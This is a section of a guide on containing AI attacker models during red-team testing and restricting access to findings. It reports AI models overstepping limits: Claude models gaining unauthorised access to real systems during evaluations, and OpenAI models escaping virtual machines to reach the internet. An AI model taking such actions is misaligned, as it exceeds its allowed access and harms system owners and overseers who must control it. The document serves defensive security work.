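### Keeping the attacker contained

An attacker model's own safeguards can stop it from carrying out attacks. When Claude's safeguards were switched on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them on the first request. An outsider would therefore find it hard to rebuild Anvil on the guarded version of Claude. Open-weight models are easier to use for such work. In tests by Oathout and colleagues with 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44%, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%.

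Developers who switch the safeguards off have to contain the model in other ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

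Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the main lesson was not to rely on a single barrier. The added controls include telling the model the limits of the test, verifying that the environment is isolated, and monitoring runs automatically. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack these environments, and the models found ways to escape virtual machines and reach the internet.

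The shop needs a simpler version of the same precautions. It should attack a copy of the assistant that is connected to invented customer records and a dummy payment system, so that a successful attack doesn't pay anyone. Before each run, a program should try to reach the real payment system from inside the test environment and confirm that it can't.

Complete logs matter when containment fails. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a group of tests that also had internet access. One of those tests contained a fourth incident, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A record of which test environments had network access would make such a search much easier.

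### Who may see the findings

Access to an unguarded model or a list of working attacks is a risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors could use models without the usual filters. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even a low-level threat actor. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. A red-teaming system should control blocking and logging separately, and logging should stay on whenever blocking is off.

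Access to the results should also be limited. Most people who work on a release need to know only how many distinct flaws the test found, how severe they are and whether the repairs worked. The text of the attacks should go only to those who confirm and repair the flaws. A universal jailbreak should be the most tightly restricted because it could work on questions that nobody has tested yet.

If a flaw lies in the underlying model, the shop should report it privately to the model's developer, because only the developer can repair it. The shop's own checks can only limit the damage. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. It has also given early versions of its classifiers to government testers in the US and UK, and reports that they found vulnerabilities both before and after release. If the shop publishes its own results,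 it should wait until the repairs have survived a new adaptive test. It can state the success rates, budgets and types of flaw without printing the attacks.
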